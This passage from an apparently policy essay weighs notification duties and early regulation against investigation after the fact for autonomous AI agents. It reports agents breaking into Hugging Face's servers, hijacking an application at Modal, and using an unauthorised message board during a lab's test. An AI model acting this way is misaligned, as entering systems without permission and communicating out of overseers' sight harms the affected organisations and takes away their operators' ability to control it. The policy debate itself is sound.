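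They also conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing the risk from autonomous systems, and want regulators to act earlier. Microsoft, which sells such systems, helped fund their work. The speed of recent intrusions supports their conclusion, since no regulator can step in during a five-minute theft. But an investigation afterwards can still change how companies behave. The AI Office sent its first requests six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which was too late to help Hugging Face but could still influence how companies train their next models.

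Company pauses and the safeguards on released models also count against the third premise, because they show that some control exists before a law applies. But that control is not guaranteed. The company that held back GPT-6.1 Astra let a test continue in June after its own staff had found agents using an unauthorised message board.

### What early rules can cost

People who would rather wait can argue most strongly against the fourth premise. The Commerce Department issued its directive very quickly, but businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. Some of them could have used the models to find flaws in their own systems. The directive was meant to keep the capability from attackers, but it also kept it from these defenders, and attackers could still use open-weight models.

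Compliance takes up defenders' time. In the blog post *a harder target*, geomastery says an Australian government review conceded that reporting duties draw scarce security staff away from responding to incidents. This account is second-hand, but the same problem arises in monitoring agents, because someone has to read each additional report.

A duty to report every boundary crossing would soon become unmanageable. If a single company ran agents a billion times and one run in a million included a reportable crossing, it would have to file 1,000 reports, or about 28 for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. A law could instead require individual reports only when an agent enters someone else's system without permission, and totals for other crossings. The Medicare incident would qualify for an individual report even though it was harmless, and so would the first use of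 the hijacked application at Modal, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

Rules can also lock in the wrong practice. If a law passed in 2025 had required companies to test each agent separately, they might have complied and still missed how readily agents follow each other. A law that required companies to read models' reasoning text could become useless if future models stop writing down what they intend. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the required outcome in law, such as a record from which an investigator can reconstruct a run, and leaving the method to standards that officials can revise. But the law then has to wait for the standards, as the EU's delay shows.

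A duty to notify avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't depend on any particular way of training or testing a model, and it will still make sense when agents' time horizons are ten times as long. Complying takes little work if the company only has to send a short first report to one official address and can supply the details later. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was five paragraphs long.
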